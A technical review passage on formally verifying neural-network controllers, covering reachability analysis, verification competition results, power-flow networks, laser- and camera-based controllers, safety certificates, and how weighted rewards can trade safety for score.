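The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines verification by reachable sets using only a condition for violation: the policy violates the requirement if and only if the whole over-approximation is unsafe. A wholly unsafe over-approximation does prove a violation, but it isn't necessary for one, since a single unsafe observation is enough. When the over-approximation is only partly unsafe, the policy may be safe or unsafe, as the vehicle example shows. Its first bound, 0 to 4, includes speeds above 2.8 that the vehicle never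 reaches. With a limit of 1.5 m/s, the same bound would also be partly unsafe, but this time the policy would be unsafe, because it drives at 2 m/s when x₁ = x₂ = 1.

Verifiers therefore often search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. A standard method, projected gradient descent, starts from one observation and repeatedly changes it in the direction that brings the output closest to unsafe. If a change takes the observation outside the region, the method moves it back inside.

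It is also easy to state the question backward. The survey defines the output set as the unsafe outputs, but the formula in its lidar example describes the safe ones, in which turning left or right scores higher than going forward. A verifier given that formula would report a violation whenever the robot correctly turned away from the obstacle.

### Long action lists and continuous actions

When a policy scores a list of actions, proving that it won't choose a particular forbidden action takes only one comparison with each of the others, but the number of comparisons grows if many actions are forbidden. With 1,000 actions of which 100 are forbidden, the verifier has to compare each forbidden action with the 900 allowed ones, which makes 90,000 comparisons. All of them concern the same network, so the verifier can reuse much of its work on the earlier layers.

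Bounding each score separately is usually too crude. Suppose "left" scores between 1 and 3 and "forward" between 0 and 2. The ranges overlap, so the bounds can't rule out that forward scores higher, even if left always scores exactly one point more. A verifier can avoid this by adding a last layer that subtracts one score from the other and bounding the difference.

A verifier may have to split a region of inputs even when the policy is safe throughout it. Near an obstacle, for example, turning left may score higher than going forward in one part of the region, and turning right may score higher than going forward in the rest. The policy never chooses forward, but neither comparison holds across the whole region, so the verifier has to find the parts where each one does.

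For continuous actions, the simplest requirements are limits on each output. An arm with seven joints needs 14 inequalities, an upper and a lower limit for each joint. Requirements that combine outputs are harder to verify. For example, a car's sideways acceleration is its speed squared times the curvature of its path. If a policy's speed ranges from 5 to 20 m/s and its curvature from 0 to 0.05 per metre, bounding them separately gives a maximum of 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. The policy may slow down for every sharp bend, but a verifier can only prove this if it tracks how speed and curvature vary together. It also has to bound the square and the product, operations that a ReLU network does not contain.

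### What current verifiers can handle

An annual contest provides the best public evidence on the size of networks that verifiers can handle. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The organizers ran the tools on 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. Each benchmark is a set of instances, each with a network, a requirement and a time limit. The time limits in a benchmark were supposed to total no more than six hours.

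The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 instances on the regular track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437, and NNV solved only 1,101. The same 16 benchmarks had 2,709 instances in 2026, so if their sizes barely changed, the winner solved about 95%. That share is weak evidence about large controllers, because about 40% of the 2,709 instances come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers with roughly 4,000 parameters each.

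Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the July 2026 contest, which had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total. The benchmarks vary enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Task | Inputs | Parameters | Instances in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 6 | 275 | 80 |
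| Cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 4 | 203,000 | 60 |
| ml4acopf | Predicting power flow | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | 69 |
| MetaRoom | Recognizing indoor objects for robots | 5,376 | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 |
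| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 |

Control accounts for 488 of the contest's instances, or 13% of the total. These come from the first four benchmarks in the table, two variants of ACAS Xu, and a new benchmark on adaptive cruise control. The controllers have few inputs. Where a benchmark has thousands, the task is nearly always to classify an image, and the region contains only tiny changes to one picture. In MetaRoom, for instance, the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by around 0.00025 degrees. A proof shows that the label stays the same under these movements, but a robot's camera moves much further between two frames.

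LinearizeNN covers a wider range of images. Its controller steers an aircraft using camera images. For the proof, a second network generates these images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the center line, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the two networks as one, so the region can be "every position and heading within these limits" instead of a set of pixel values. This partly avoids the difficulty of describing a scene in pixels. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera might record dirt or glare that the generator wasn't trained to produce.

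Verifiers can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. In a test that Ladner and colleagues include, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six such image classifiers. It ran out of time on 2,994 questions, or 5%, and on 14% of those about the worst network.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In 2025 the organizers found that replaying a counterexample on different hardware sometimes gave a different output, because computers round numbers in slightly different ways. Three tools had wrong or unsupported answers when the organizers counted only counterexamples that violated the requirement exactly, and five did when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The number rose partly because a tolerance can make a requirement that holds appear to fail. α,β-CROWN had no errors in either count. SobolBox had by far the most, 55 and 437, but it relies on sampling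 and does not claim that its "safe" verdicts are sound.

A proof about a controller should therefore leave some margin. Many verifiers model exact arithmetic, but the vehicle's computer rounds numbers. The gap between 2.67 and 2.8 m/s is far larger than any rounding error in such a small network, but a proof that the speed stays below 2.8 by only a billionth might not hold on the vehicle's hardware.

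In 2026, α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. The contest includes two benchmarks that test the verifiers themselves. One consists of 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, rewritten as networks, and the other hides counterexamples where standard searches are unlikely to find them. A verifier loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one. As a stronger safeguard, Kaulen and colleagues propose the long-term goal of requiring verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier's own code.

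### Mapping the unsafe observations

When a policy fails the check, its designers will want to know where, so they can retrain it or block its actions there. An exact map can be very slow to compute. In Marzari and colleagues' survey, it took 6,352 seconds for the collision avoidance task. They also compared three approximate methods on this task and on three reinforcement learning tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and bringing an aircraft into formation. The table shows how much of the unsafe region each method found and how long it took.

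| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 90.8% in 13 s | 90.5% in 0.7 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Spacecraft landing | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Aircraft formation | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

PREMAP had an error of zero in this comparison, while the two ProVe methods, which use sampling, had errors of up to 0.5%. The more serious shortcoming is that the maps miss between 10% and 25% of the unsafe region on the three reinforcement learning tasks. A system that blocked the policy only in the mapped areas would therefore still let it make unsafe decisions elsewhere.

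Blocking requires a map that contains every unsafe observation, even if it also includes some safe ones. Methods for building such maps exist, but the survey reports that they scale poorly to large policies. The maps in the table are more useful for retraining, where finding three quarters of the failures in a few seconds already helps a great deal.

### Networks that predict power flow

Grid operators regularly solve a problem called AC optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest way to run the generators while meeting demand and keeping every voltage, power line and generator within its limits. The equations are nonlinear and slow to solve on a large grid. A neural network can predict the solution much faster, but its predictions may break the limits.

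*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports worst-case violations for such networks on four test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Unlike most image proofs, its proofs cover the whole operating range the networks were trained for, in which each load can take any value between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The largest grid has 503 loads, each described by two numbers, so its network has 1,006 inputs.

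Exact mixed-integer methods stall on this problem for two reasons. The network for the largest grid has 750 ReLUs, and each one that can switch between active and inactive needs its own yes-or-no variable. The limits also involve products, such as power, which is voltage times current. Solvers often cannot handle problems of this size that combine products with yes-or-no variables. Giraud and colleagues used linear bounds and branch-and-bound instead. Since α,β-CROWN only checks whether a violation can exceed a given threshold, they ran it repeatedly, raising or lowering the threshold after each result. When the verifier ran out of time, they kept the last threshold it had proved, so the final figure is always a true upper bound, though it may be loose.

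They also trained a second version of each network with a penalty on its worst-case bounds, which CROWN can compute fast enough to use throughout training. The table shows the proved bounds on violations for networks that predict the voltage at every bus, first without the penalty and then with it. The generator and voltage figures are in "per unit", which for voltage means multiples of the nominal value.

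| Grid | Generator power | Bus voltage | Line flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 68.89 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 |
| 118 buses | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
| 300 buses | 171.85 → 17.20 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793 buses | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

On the smallest grid, the second network provably never overloads a line. Elsewhere, the remaining bounds are too large to be useful. For example, a voltage could still fall outside the permitted range by up to 35% of its nominal value, and Giraud and colleagues agree that this figure may need to be reduced further.

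The improvement is also partly in the proof rather than the predictions. On the 793-bus grid, the worst voltage violation among 5,000 test cases was 0.01 without the penalty and 0.05 with it, so the network with the penalty did slightly worse on this measure. Its true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35, while the other network's is known only to lie between 0.01 and 53. The penalty made the network much easier to bound, which is valuable in itself, but the drop from 53 to 0.35 does not show that the violations became 150 times smaller. The penalty also reduced the match between predicted and actual demand at individual buses from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power, the part that does useful work.

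Some of the looseness comes from the physics. The current in a line depends on the difference between the voltages at its two ends, and when the line's impedance is very low, a tiny difference drives a large current. In an example from Giraud and colleagues, a voltage error of 0.01 per unit becomes a current error of about 50 per unit. Loose bounds on the voltages therefore lead to extremely loose bounds on power.

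A different design predicts only the generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power flow solver. This guarantees that supply and demand balance. The proved bounds on generator voltage are also tighter, and with the penalty they are 0.1 per unit or less on all four grids. But the solver works by repeated approximation, and the verifier cannot compute bounds through that process, so it proves none for the line flows or the voltages at other buses.

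Su and Zhao used α,β-CROWN for another grid problem, on a modified 500-bus model of part of South Carolina. Their network estimates whether the generators will stay in step after a disturbance, which normally takes a slow simulation. The verifier checks that the estimate stays within the safe range for every error, up to a set size, in the forecasts of demand and renewable power. If the check fails, the method looks for generator settings with a larger safety margin. The proof covers only the network's estimate, so the grid could still be unstable if that estimate is wrong.

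These grid networks were all trained by supervised learning, on examples with known answers, rather than by reinforcement learning. Giraud and colleagues used 40,000 demand scenarios per grid, with their computed solutions. The same bounds would apply to a network trained by reinforcement learning, since a verifier examines only the finished network. But each demand scenario here is a separate problem, while a grid controller must act repeatedly, and a generator can change its output by only a limited amount between decisions. Giraud and colleagues leave such limits to future work.

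## Proofs about whole runs of a controlled system

A controller that acts ten times a second makes 70 decisions in seven seconds, and each one affects what it observes next. To verify such a run, an engineer needs both the network and a model of the physical system. The main method is reachability analysis, which computes, for each decision, a set containing every state the system could reach after it, and possibly some it could not, and checks that the set contains no unsafe states.

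### Following a set of states through the loop

The analysis repeats four steps:

1. Enclose the possible states (at first, the starting states) in a simple shape such as a box.
2. Bound the actions that the policy can choose anywhere in this shape, using the methods for single decisions.
3. Apply the equations of motion to the states and actions together. This gives a new shape that contains every possible next state.
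4. Check the new shape for unsafe states, then start again from it.

A real car also moves between decisions, so the third step often has to enclose the states in between as well.

Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the center of its lane, with negative values for the left. It starts within 1 metre of the center and must stay within 2 metres. At each step, a network with two ReLUs chooses a sideways movement

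u = ½ max(0, −x) − ½ max(0, x)

and the next position is x + u. Since u always equals −x/2, the car halves its distance from the center every time and never comes close to the limit.

Interval arithmetic cannot prove this. For x between −1 and 1, it gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for u, and so a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for x + u. To reach 1.5, a car 1 metre to the right would have to move another half metre to the right, which the policy never does. The next step starts from this wider range and gives positions up to 2.25 metres, which is over the limit.

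Linear bounds keep some of the connection between x and u. They show that u is within r/4 of −x/2 whenever x is between −r and r, so the next position is at most ¾r from the center. The table compares the two methods' bounds with the car's true greatest distance from the center, in metres.

| Decisions | True distance | Linear bounds | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
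| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 57.7 |

After ten decisions, even the linear bound is about 58 times too large. It still proves the requirement, because the policy pulls the car back faster than the error grows.

Splitting the starting range at x = 0 would make the linear bounds exact, since the policy is linear on each side. But the computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of state variables, so many tools use set representations that keep more information than a box. For example, a Taylor model describes each later state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval, which preserves the link between starting and later states.

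*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls scalability "the central obstacle" in this field. Tools that propagate a set of states step by step lose too much precision, while tools that encode the network and the physics as one mixed-integer program cannot handle large networks. The paper's method represents the network and the physics in a single graph, computes linear bounds across it, and splits either the network's units or the ranges of the state.

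Verifiers can also work backward from the unsafe states. In the example, the car can be more than 2 metres from the center only if it was more than 4 metres away one step earlier. The interval bound after the first step is 1.5 metres, so the second step is safe even though its own interval bound is 2.25 metres. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides a run, analyzing some steps forward from the start and the rest backward from the unsafe states. If the forward and backward sets do not overlap, the system is safe. To prove that the system reaches a goal, verifiers need a backward set that contains only states certain to reach it, and the forward set must lie entirely inside that set. Backward analysis has received much less attention than forward analysis, partly because the known techniques scaled poorly, according to *The FABRIC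 Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026).

### The 2026 ARCH competition

ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, runs an annual competition for tools that verify closed-loop systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks. The systems have at most 12 state variables, and no controller has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons. By comparison, one image classifier in the 2026 contest for verifying single decisions has about 150,000 inputs.

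Some benchmarks come in several versions, and not every tool attempted all of them. The tools' own result tables give these totals:

| Tool | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

These totals somewhat overstate what the tools achieved, because several proofs cover less than the benchmark requires. The aircraft collision benchmark requires a proof for every acceleration a pilot might choose, but the tools' proofs rely on a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing it. CORA's proof for a pole balanced on a cart covers only 40% of the starting range in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of the starting region. That controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the analysis has to go through 500 decisions.

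The tools differ greatly on the quadrotor, a small drone with 12 state variables. CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds and cut the starting region into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could verify it only after shrinking six starting ranges to a hundredth of their width, which leaves one part in 10¹² of the original region.

Most of the controllers did not come from reinforcement learning. For example, the networks for the pendulums, the airplane, the unicycle and attitude control learned to copy existing controllers. Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning for only two benchmarks, a robot navigation task and a spacecraft docking task.

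In the navigation task, a robot has to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal area after six seconds. There are two controllers of the same size, one trained by standard reinforcement learning and the other trained on sets of nearby states instead of single states, so that small changes in its input would not change its behavior much.

| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
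| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result | 33 s |

CORA was about 180 times as fast on the robust controller as on the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting region into 640 boxes for the standard controller but only 25 for the robust one. The way a policy is trained can therefore affect the difficulty of verification more than the number of inputs or units, which is the same for both controllers.

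The docking task remains unsolved, although its only four state variables are a spacecraft's position and velocity in two dimensions. The spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre between it and the craft it is approaching. Simulated runs look safe, but CORA's reachable set "explodes" over the 40 seconds. JuliaReach could not prove the requirement either, and there is no listed result for the other two tools.

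Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit. The starting region also leaves almost no margin. At its nearest corner, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest starting speed is 0.396 m/s. A verifier that overestimates the speed by 2% will report a possible violation before the controller acts. JuliaReach did find a proof once it halved the range of starting velocities.

immrax assumes that the network adjusts its action continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each action until the next decision. On the single pendulum it found a violation, while the other three tools proved the original version safe. Both results can be right, because they concern different systems. On the attitude control benchmark, immrax's table reports a violation and the accompanying text a proof, so that result is unclear.

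The competition used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025, with essentially the same outcomes. The main change in 2026 was speed. For example, JuliaReach now takes 14 minutes instead of 40 for one version of the double pendulum.

### A racing car guided by laser

All these controllers receive a few numbers such as position and speed. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested policies that receive raw sensor readings instead. They trained the policies to steer a small racing car through corridors and tried to prove that the car would never come within 30 centimetres of a wall.

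The car drove at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. Its laser scanner measured the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of 1,081 rays spanning 270 degrees, but the policies used only 21, 41 or 61 of these rays. They chose a steering angle ten times a second, up to 15 degrees to either side. The proof had to cover seven seconds, long enough to take one right-angled corner, from any starting point in a strip 20 centimetres wide.

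Simple geometry predicts the length of each ray from the car's position and heading, but the formula depends on which wall the ray hits. If the verifier knows the heading only within a range, a ray that points near a corner could hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both cases. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Rays almost parallel to a wall cause another problem, because a tiny change in heading greatly changes their length.

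The reward gave 10 points for every step without a crash and subtracted 100 for a crash. Outside turns, it also subtracted 0.05 times the square of the steering angle, to encourage smooth steering that would be easier to verify. If the angle is in degrees, the penalty for full steering is 11.25 points, more than the 10 points for a step without a crash. The study has no comparison with policies trained without this term, so it doesn't show how much the term helped.

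The verifier, Verisig, divided the starting strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, or narrower where that failed, and analyzed each piece separately. The researchers gave up on a controller if ten hours were not enough to analyze pieces 0.1 centimetres wide. Every network had two hidden layers.

| Rays | Units per layer | Controllers verified | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 64 | 5 of 6 | 1.1–2.4 hours |
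| 21 | 128 | 5 of 6 | 3.8–6.4 hours |
| 41 | 64 | 1 of 1, with gaps | 3.3 hours |
| 41 | 128 | 0 of 1 | Unfinished |
| 61 | 64 | 0 of 1 | Unfinished |
| 61 | 128 | 0 of 1 | Unfinished |

The proof for the 41-ray controller split the strip into 100 pieces, which would take about two weeks to check one after another. Two pieces were still unfinished after 24 hours, so the proof does not cover the whole strip. Analyzing the network took only about a tenth of the computing time. The rest went into the model of the car and its laser, so a much faster network verifier would barely have shortened the work.

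Ivanov and colleagues then tested the twelve 21-ray controllers on the real car, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the model. Each controller drove ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified corridor. The car avoided crashing in 109 of 120 runs (91%) with the surfaces covered, but in only 72 of 120 (60%) without the covers.

Whether a controller had been verified did not predict how safely it drove in these runs. With the surfaces covered, the ten verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20. In the unmodified corridor, one verified controller crashed in all ten of its runs, while one unverified controller was safe in eight. Two unverified controllers are too few for a firm comparison, but the verified controllers' crashes show that a proof did not guarantee safe driving.

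The cause was the laser, because a shiny surface can deflect a ray so that it never returns. The scanner then reports open space where there is a wall. The proofs assumed that every ray returns the correct distance. When the researchers removed five random rays near the corner in simulation, four verified controllers were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. They also tried to train policies that could cope with missing rays, but did not succeed with the learning algorithms they used.

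### Laser and camera inputs since 2020

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies laser-guided robots with about as few readings as the earlier racing car study, and proves less. He and colleagues group the laser readings into 20 values and keep the hidden layers to 26 units so that a verifier can handle the network. At each state the robot visits, the verifier takes 2.5 seconds to bound the speeds and turning rates that the policy could choose if its observations were slightly wrong. A program then simulates nine combinations of speed and turning rate for one control interval and checks for collisions. The verifier proves the bounds on the actions, but He and colleagues state that the collision check does not prove closed-loop safety.

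The share of states that pass this check is also a poor guide to the number of crashes. It was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% on a real robot, but the robot collided in 1.7% of simulated runs and 8.0% of real ones. Even in simulated runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of the states passed. A robot can crash even if only a few of the many states in a run are dangerous.

Cameras are harder still, because no formula gives the image that a camera will record in a given state. One solution is to verify a simpler controller and measure how closely it matches the real one. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) trains small networks to imitate an image-based controller using only state variables such as position and speed. It computes reachable sets for the small networks, then widens these sets to allow for the difference between the small networks and the image-based controller.

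Geng and colleagues estimate that difference by conformal prediction. For example, they could start both controllers from the same state in 99 random runs, record the largest gap between the two paths in each run, and sort the 99 gaps from smallest to largest. With a probability of at least 95%, the largest gap in a new random run will be no larger than the 95th. The method needs no model of the camera, but the guarantee is statistical and holds only for starting states drawn the same way as the 99. They tested it on three standard control exercises: a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a car that must climb out of a valley.

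Another approach replaces the camera with an image generator, as in the taxiing benchmark for single decisions. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) applies it to an aircraft that has to stay on a runway 20 metres wide, with images of only 8 by 16 pixels. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from each image, and a fixed formula turns the estimate into a steering angle. The method could verify 90% of the state space when the controller acted once a second, 76% at ten times a second, and none of it at 100 times a second.

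The result looks paradoxical because more frequent control normally makes a system safer. It arises because the method divides the state space into 128 by 128 cells and records only which cells the aircraft can enter next. Each cell is about 16 centimetres wide. In a hundredth of a second, an aircraft heading 10 degrees off course drifts less than 1 centimetre, but if it starts at the edge of a cell, it enters the next one. The analysis must then include every position in that cell, even the far edge. After 100 steps, or one second, the analysis allows for a drift of almost 16 metres, while the real aircraft would drift less than 1 metre.

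ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also analyzed a controller that acts continuously, replacing the network in each cell with a linear formula and an error margin. This gave a verifiable area of 84%. The result is a proof only if the error margins are large enough. Existing verifiers could not determine whether this was true for about 80% of the cells, and the margin was too small in a few cells.

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses image generators to verify policies trained by reinforcement learning. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator that produces exactly one image for each state. Earlier generators also took random numbers as input. These had no physical meaning, so the verifier had to cover many images that no camera would record. Removing the random inputs made the bounds on how well a run meets its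 requirement 1.9 to 69 times narrower. But the resulting proofs do not cover changes in light or weather.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports the strongest result so far. The task is emergency braking for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the car's distance from the obstacle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 m/s. The controller uses a camera image and the true speed to set how hard the car brakes, 20 times a second. The table shows how much of the starting region each analysis resolved, either by proving the states safe or by finding a violation. The first three rows are from the 2025 study.

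| Task | Images | Time covered | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96 × 96, grey | 1 s | 96% |
| Pole on a cart | 96 × 96, grey | 0.4 s | 92% |
| Braking from 6–8 metres | 96 × 96, grey | 2 s | 44% |
| Emergency braking | 32 × 32, grey | 11.9 s | 100% |
| Emergency braking | 32 × 32, color | 11.9 s | 82% |

For the grey images, 6,536 of 10,000 cells were safe and 3,464 contained an unsafe state. An earlier method left 38% of the cells undecided. Forward analysis accounted for 2,208 of the 3,867 cells newly proved safe, and backward analysis for 1,105.

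In most of the unsafe cells, no controller could prevent a crash, because the car is too close to stop. With full braking, the car in this model slows by 7.93 m/s each second, so its stopping distance at speed v is v²/15.86 metres. Averaged over all speeds up to 30 m/s, this is 18.9 metres, or 32% of the 60-metre range.

The complete proof took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, for a system with only two state variables. It also uses the less realistic of the two image generators. On a common measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, that generator's images score 0.45 against frames not used in training, while the color generator's images score 0.82. The color generator's inputs also represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof that uses it covers a definite range of conditions. The analysis with the color generator is unfinished, and 1,822 of its 1,825 unresolved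 cells are ones it has not reached yet. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full analysis would take about 3,600 hours.

For the color images, they also replaced the network that estimates the distance. The original uses attention, a mechanism for which verifiers still compute only loose bounds. In about ten hours of computing, they verified 120 cells with the replacement and 10 with the original. But the replacement's distance estimates are off by 38 centimetres on average, compared with 17 for the original. A designer who needs a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate controller.

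All these guarantees apply only to the generated images. In the braking study, even the frames used to judge the generator come from a driving simulator, and no theorem links its images to those of a real camera.

### Certificates for unlimited time

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed period, and its errors accumulate from step to step. A certificate can avoid both problems. It is a function that assigns each state a number, chosen so that checking a single step is enough to prove a property of all later steps.

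A barrier certificate B proves that a system stays safe. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- If B is zero or negative now, it is still zero or negative after the next step.

For the car in its lane, B(x) = |x| − 1.5 meets all three conditions. Starting states are within 1 metre of the center, so B is at most −0.5. Unsafe states are more than 2 metres away, so B is above 0.5. If the car is within 1.5 metres now, it will be within 0.75 metres after the next step. The car therefore never leaves its lane. Linear bounds can prove the third condition because they put the car within 1.125 metres after one step. Interval bounds are too loose to prove it, since they only put the car within 2.25 metres, which is over the 1.5-metre limit.

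A Lyapunov function V proves that a system approaches a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. To prove that the system arrives within a limited time, V has to fall by at least some fixed amount at each step. For example, let V(x) = |x| and suppose the car should get within 0.1 metres of the center. V starts at 1 or less and falls by more than 0.05 per step until the car gets there, so the car needs at most 20 steps, though it actually needs four. *Lyapunov barrier certificates* combine Lyapunov functions with barrier certificates, and *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) applies them to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

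For most systems, nobody can guess a suitable function, so researchers train a second neural network to act as the certificate. Training penalizes the network at sampled states that violate one of the conditions. A verifier then searches for violations between the samples and adds any it finds to the training data. Training and verification repeat until the verifier proves that no violations remain. This proof is necessary because a network can satisfy the conditions at a million sampled states and still violate them between samples. It also makes the certificate valid regardless of how the network was trained.

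The check combines the policy, the model of the physical system and the certificate over a single step, so the single-decision verifiers can be applied to it. However, the conditions have to hold throughout a region of states, including states that no run from the starting set would reach, and covering a region gets harder with every additional dimension. Close to the target, V can only fall by tiny amounts, which leaves the verifier almost no margin, so proofs often leave out a small area around the target.

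Verified certificates are therefore still limited to small systems. In the 2026 contest for single-decision verifiers, the benchmarks on stability and safety certificates have between two and six inputs, at most half as many as the quadrotor's state variables. If training fails to find a certificate, the controller may still be safe, because a suitable function may exist that the network did not learn.

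A certificate depends on the model, just as reachability analysis does. For the racing car, the third condition would have to hold for every scan the laser can return, including scans with missing rays. If the model leaves out those scans, the certificate can be valid in the model while the real car hits the wall.

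## Evidence on whether rewards express the requirement

A policy can break a rule and still score well, so a high reward score does not by itself show that the policy is safe. How often it can do so depends on how heavily violations are weighted in the reward relative to everything else. Developers may still be tempted to treat a high score as a sign of safety, because they usually have reward scores long before they have a proof.

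### What a weighted sum trades away

Suppose a driving reward gives 100 points for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If the car crashes with probability p, driving has an average score of

100(1 − p) − 50p = 100 − 150p

This is above 0 whenever p is less than two thirds, so a car that crashes on 60% of its trips scores higher than one that stays parked.

Training won't necessarily produce such a car, because avoiding a crash still raises the score. But a car can score very well and still crash unacceptably often. A car that crashes on 1% of its trips and completes the rest averages 98.5 points, the same as a car that never crashes but stays parked 1.5% of the time.

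A larger penalty helps. For driving to break even at one crash in a million trips, the penalty for a crash has to be about 100 million points. But the car crashes constantly early in training, and with a penalty this large it may learn not to drive.

Developers often add reward terms that give the car more frequent feedback, and these change the trade-off. Suppose the crash penalty stays at 50 points, but the car also earns 0.1 points for every second at its target speed. A ten-minute trip then scores up to 160 points and a crash halfway scores −20, so driving breaks even with staying parked at a crash probability of 89%. On a 20-minute trip, a crash halfway scores +10, which beats staying parked even if the crash is certain.

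Comfort and lane-keeping terms also affect when reducing crash risk raises the score. In the original reward, crashing instead of arriving lowers the score by 150 points. If hard braking loses 2 points, it raises the average score only when it removes a crash risk of more than 2/150, or 1.3%. If leaving the center of the lane loses half a point per second, giving a cyclist more room for six seconds loses 3 points and raises the average score only when it removes a crash risk of more than 2%. A reward with ten terms has 45 such trade-offs between pairs of terms. Some of them also depend on how often the controller acts, because going from 10 to 20 decisions a second doubles the total from each per-step penalty over the same period but leaves the crash penalty unchanged.

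An assembly robot can have the same problem. Suppose it earns 100 points for pushing a peg into a hole, but loses 1 point per second and 0.01 points per second for each newton of contact force. The force must never exceed 50 newtons. If the robot inserts the peg gently, at 20 newtons, it takes ten seconds and loses 12 points. If it forces the peg in at 200 newtons, it takes two seconds and loses 6 points, so it scores higher by violating the limit even though the reward penalizes force.

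### An audit of published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues audited the rewards in 19 papers. These included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from specialist driving venues. They examined ten papers in depth, mostly with help from the people who wrote them, and devised eight checks.

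| Check | Result or example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward guide behavior instead of measuring outcomes? | Clearly so in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash halfway above staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | The other 2 accept more crashes than drunk teenagers have |
| Can a policy learn a loophole? | A racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
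| Does it leave out something that matters? | Example: progress counts, but passengers' experience does not |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | Example: separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose teams described their process |
| Does the paper fully describe the problem? | 1 of 10 does |

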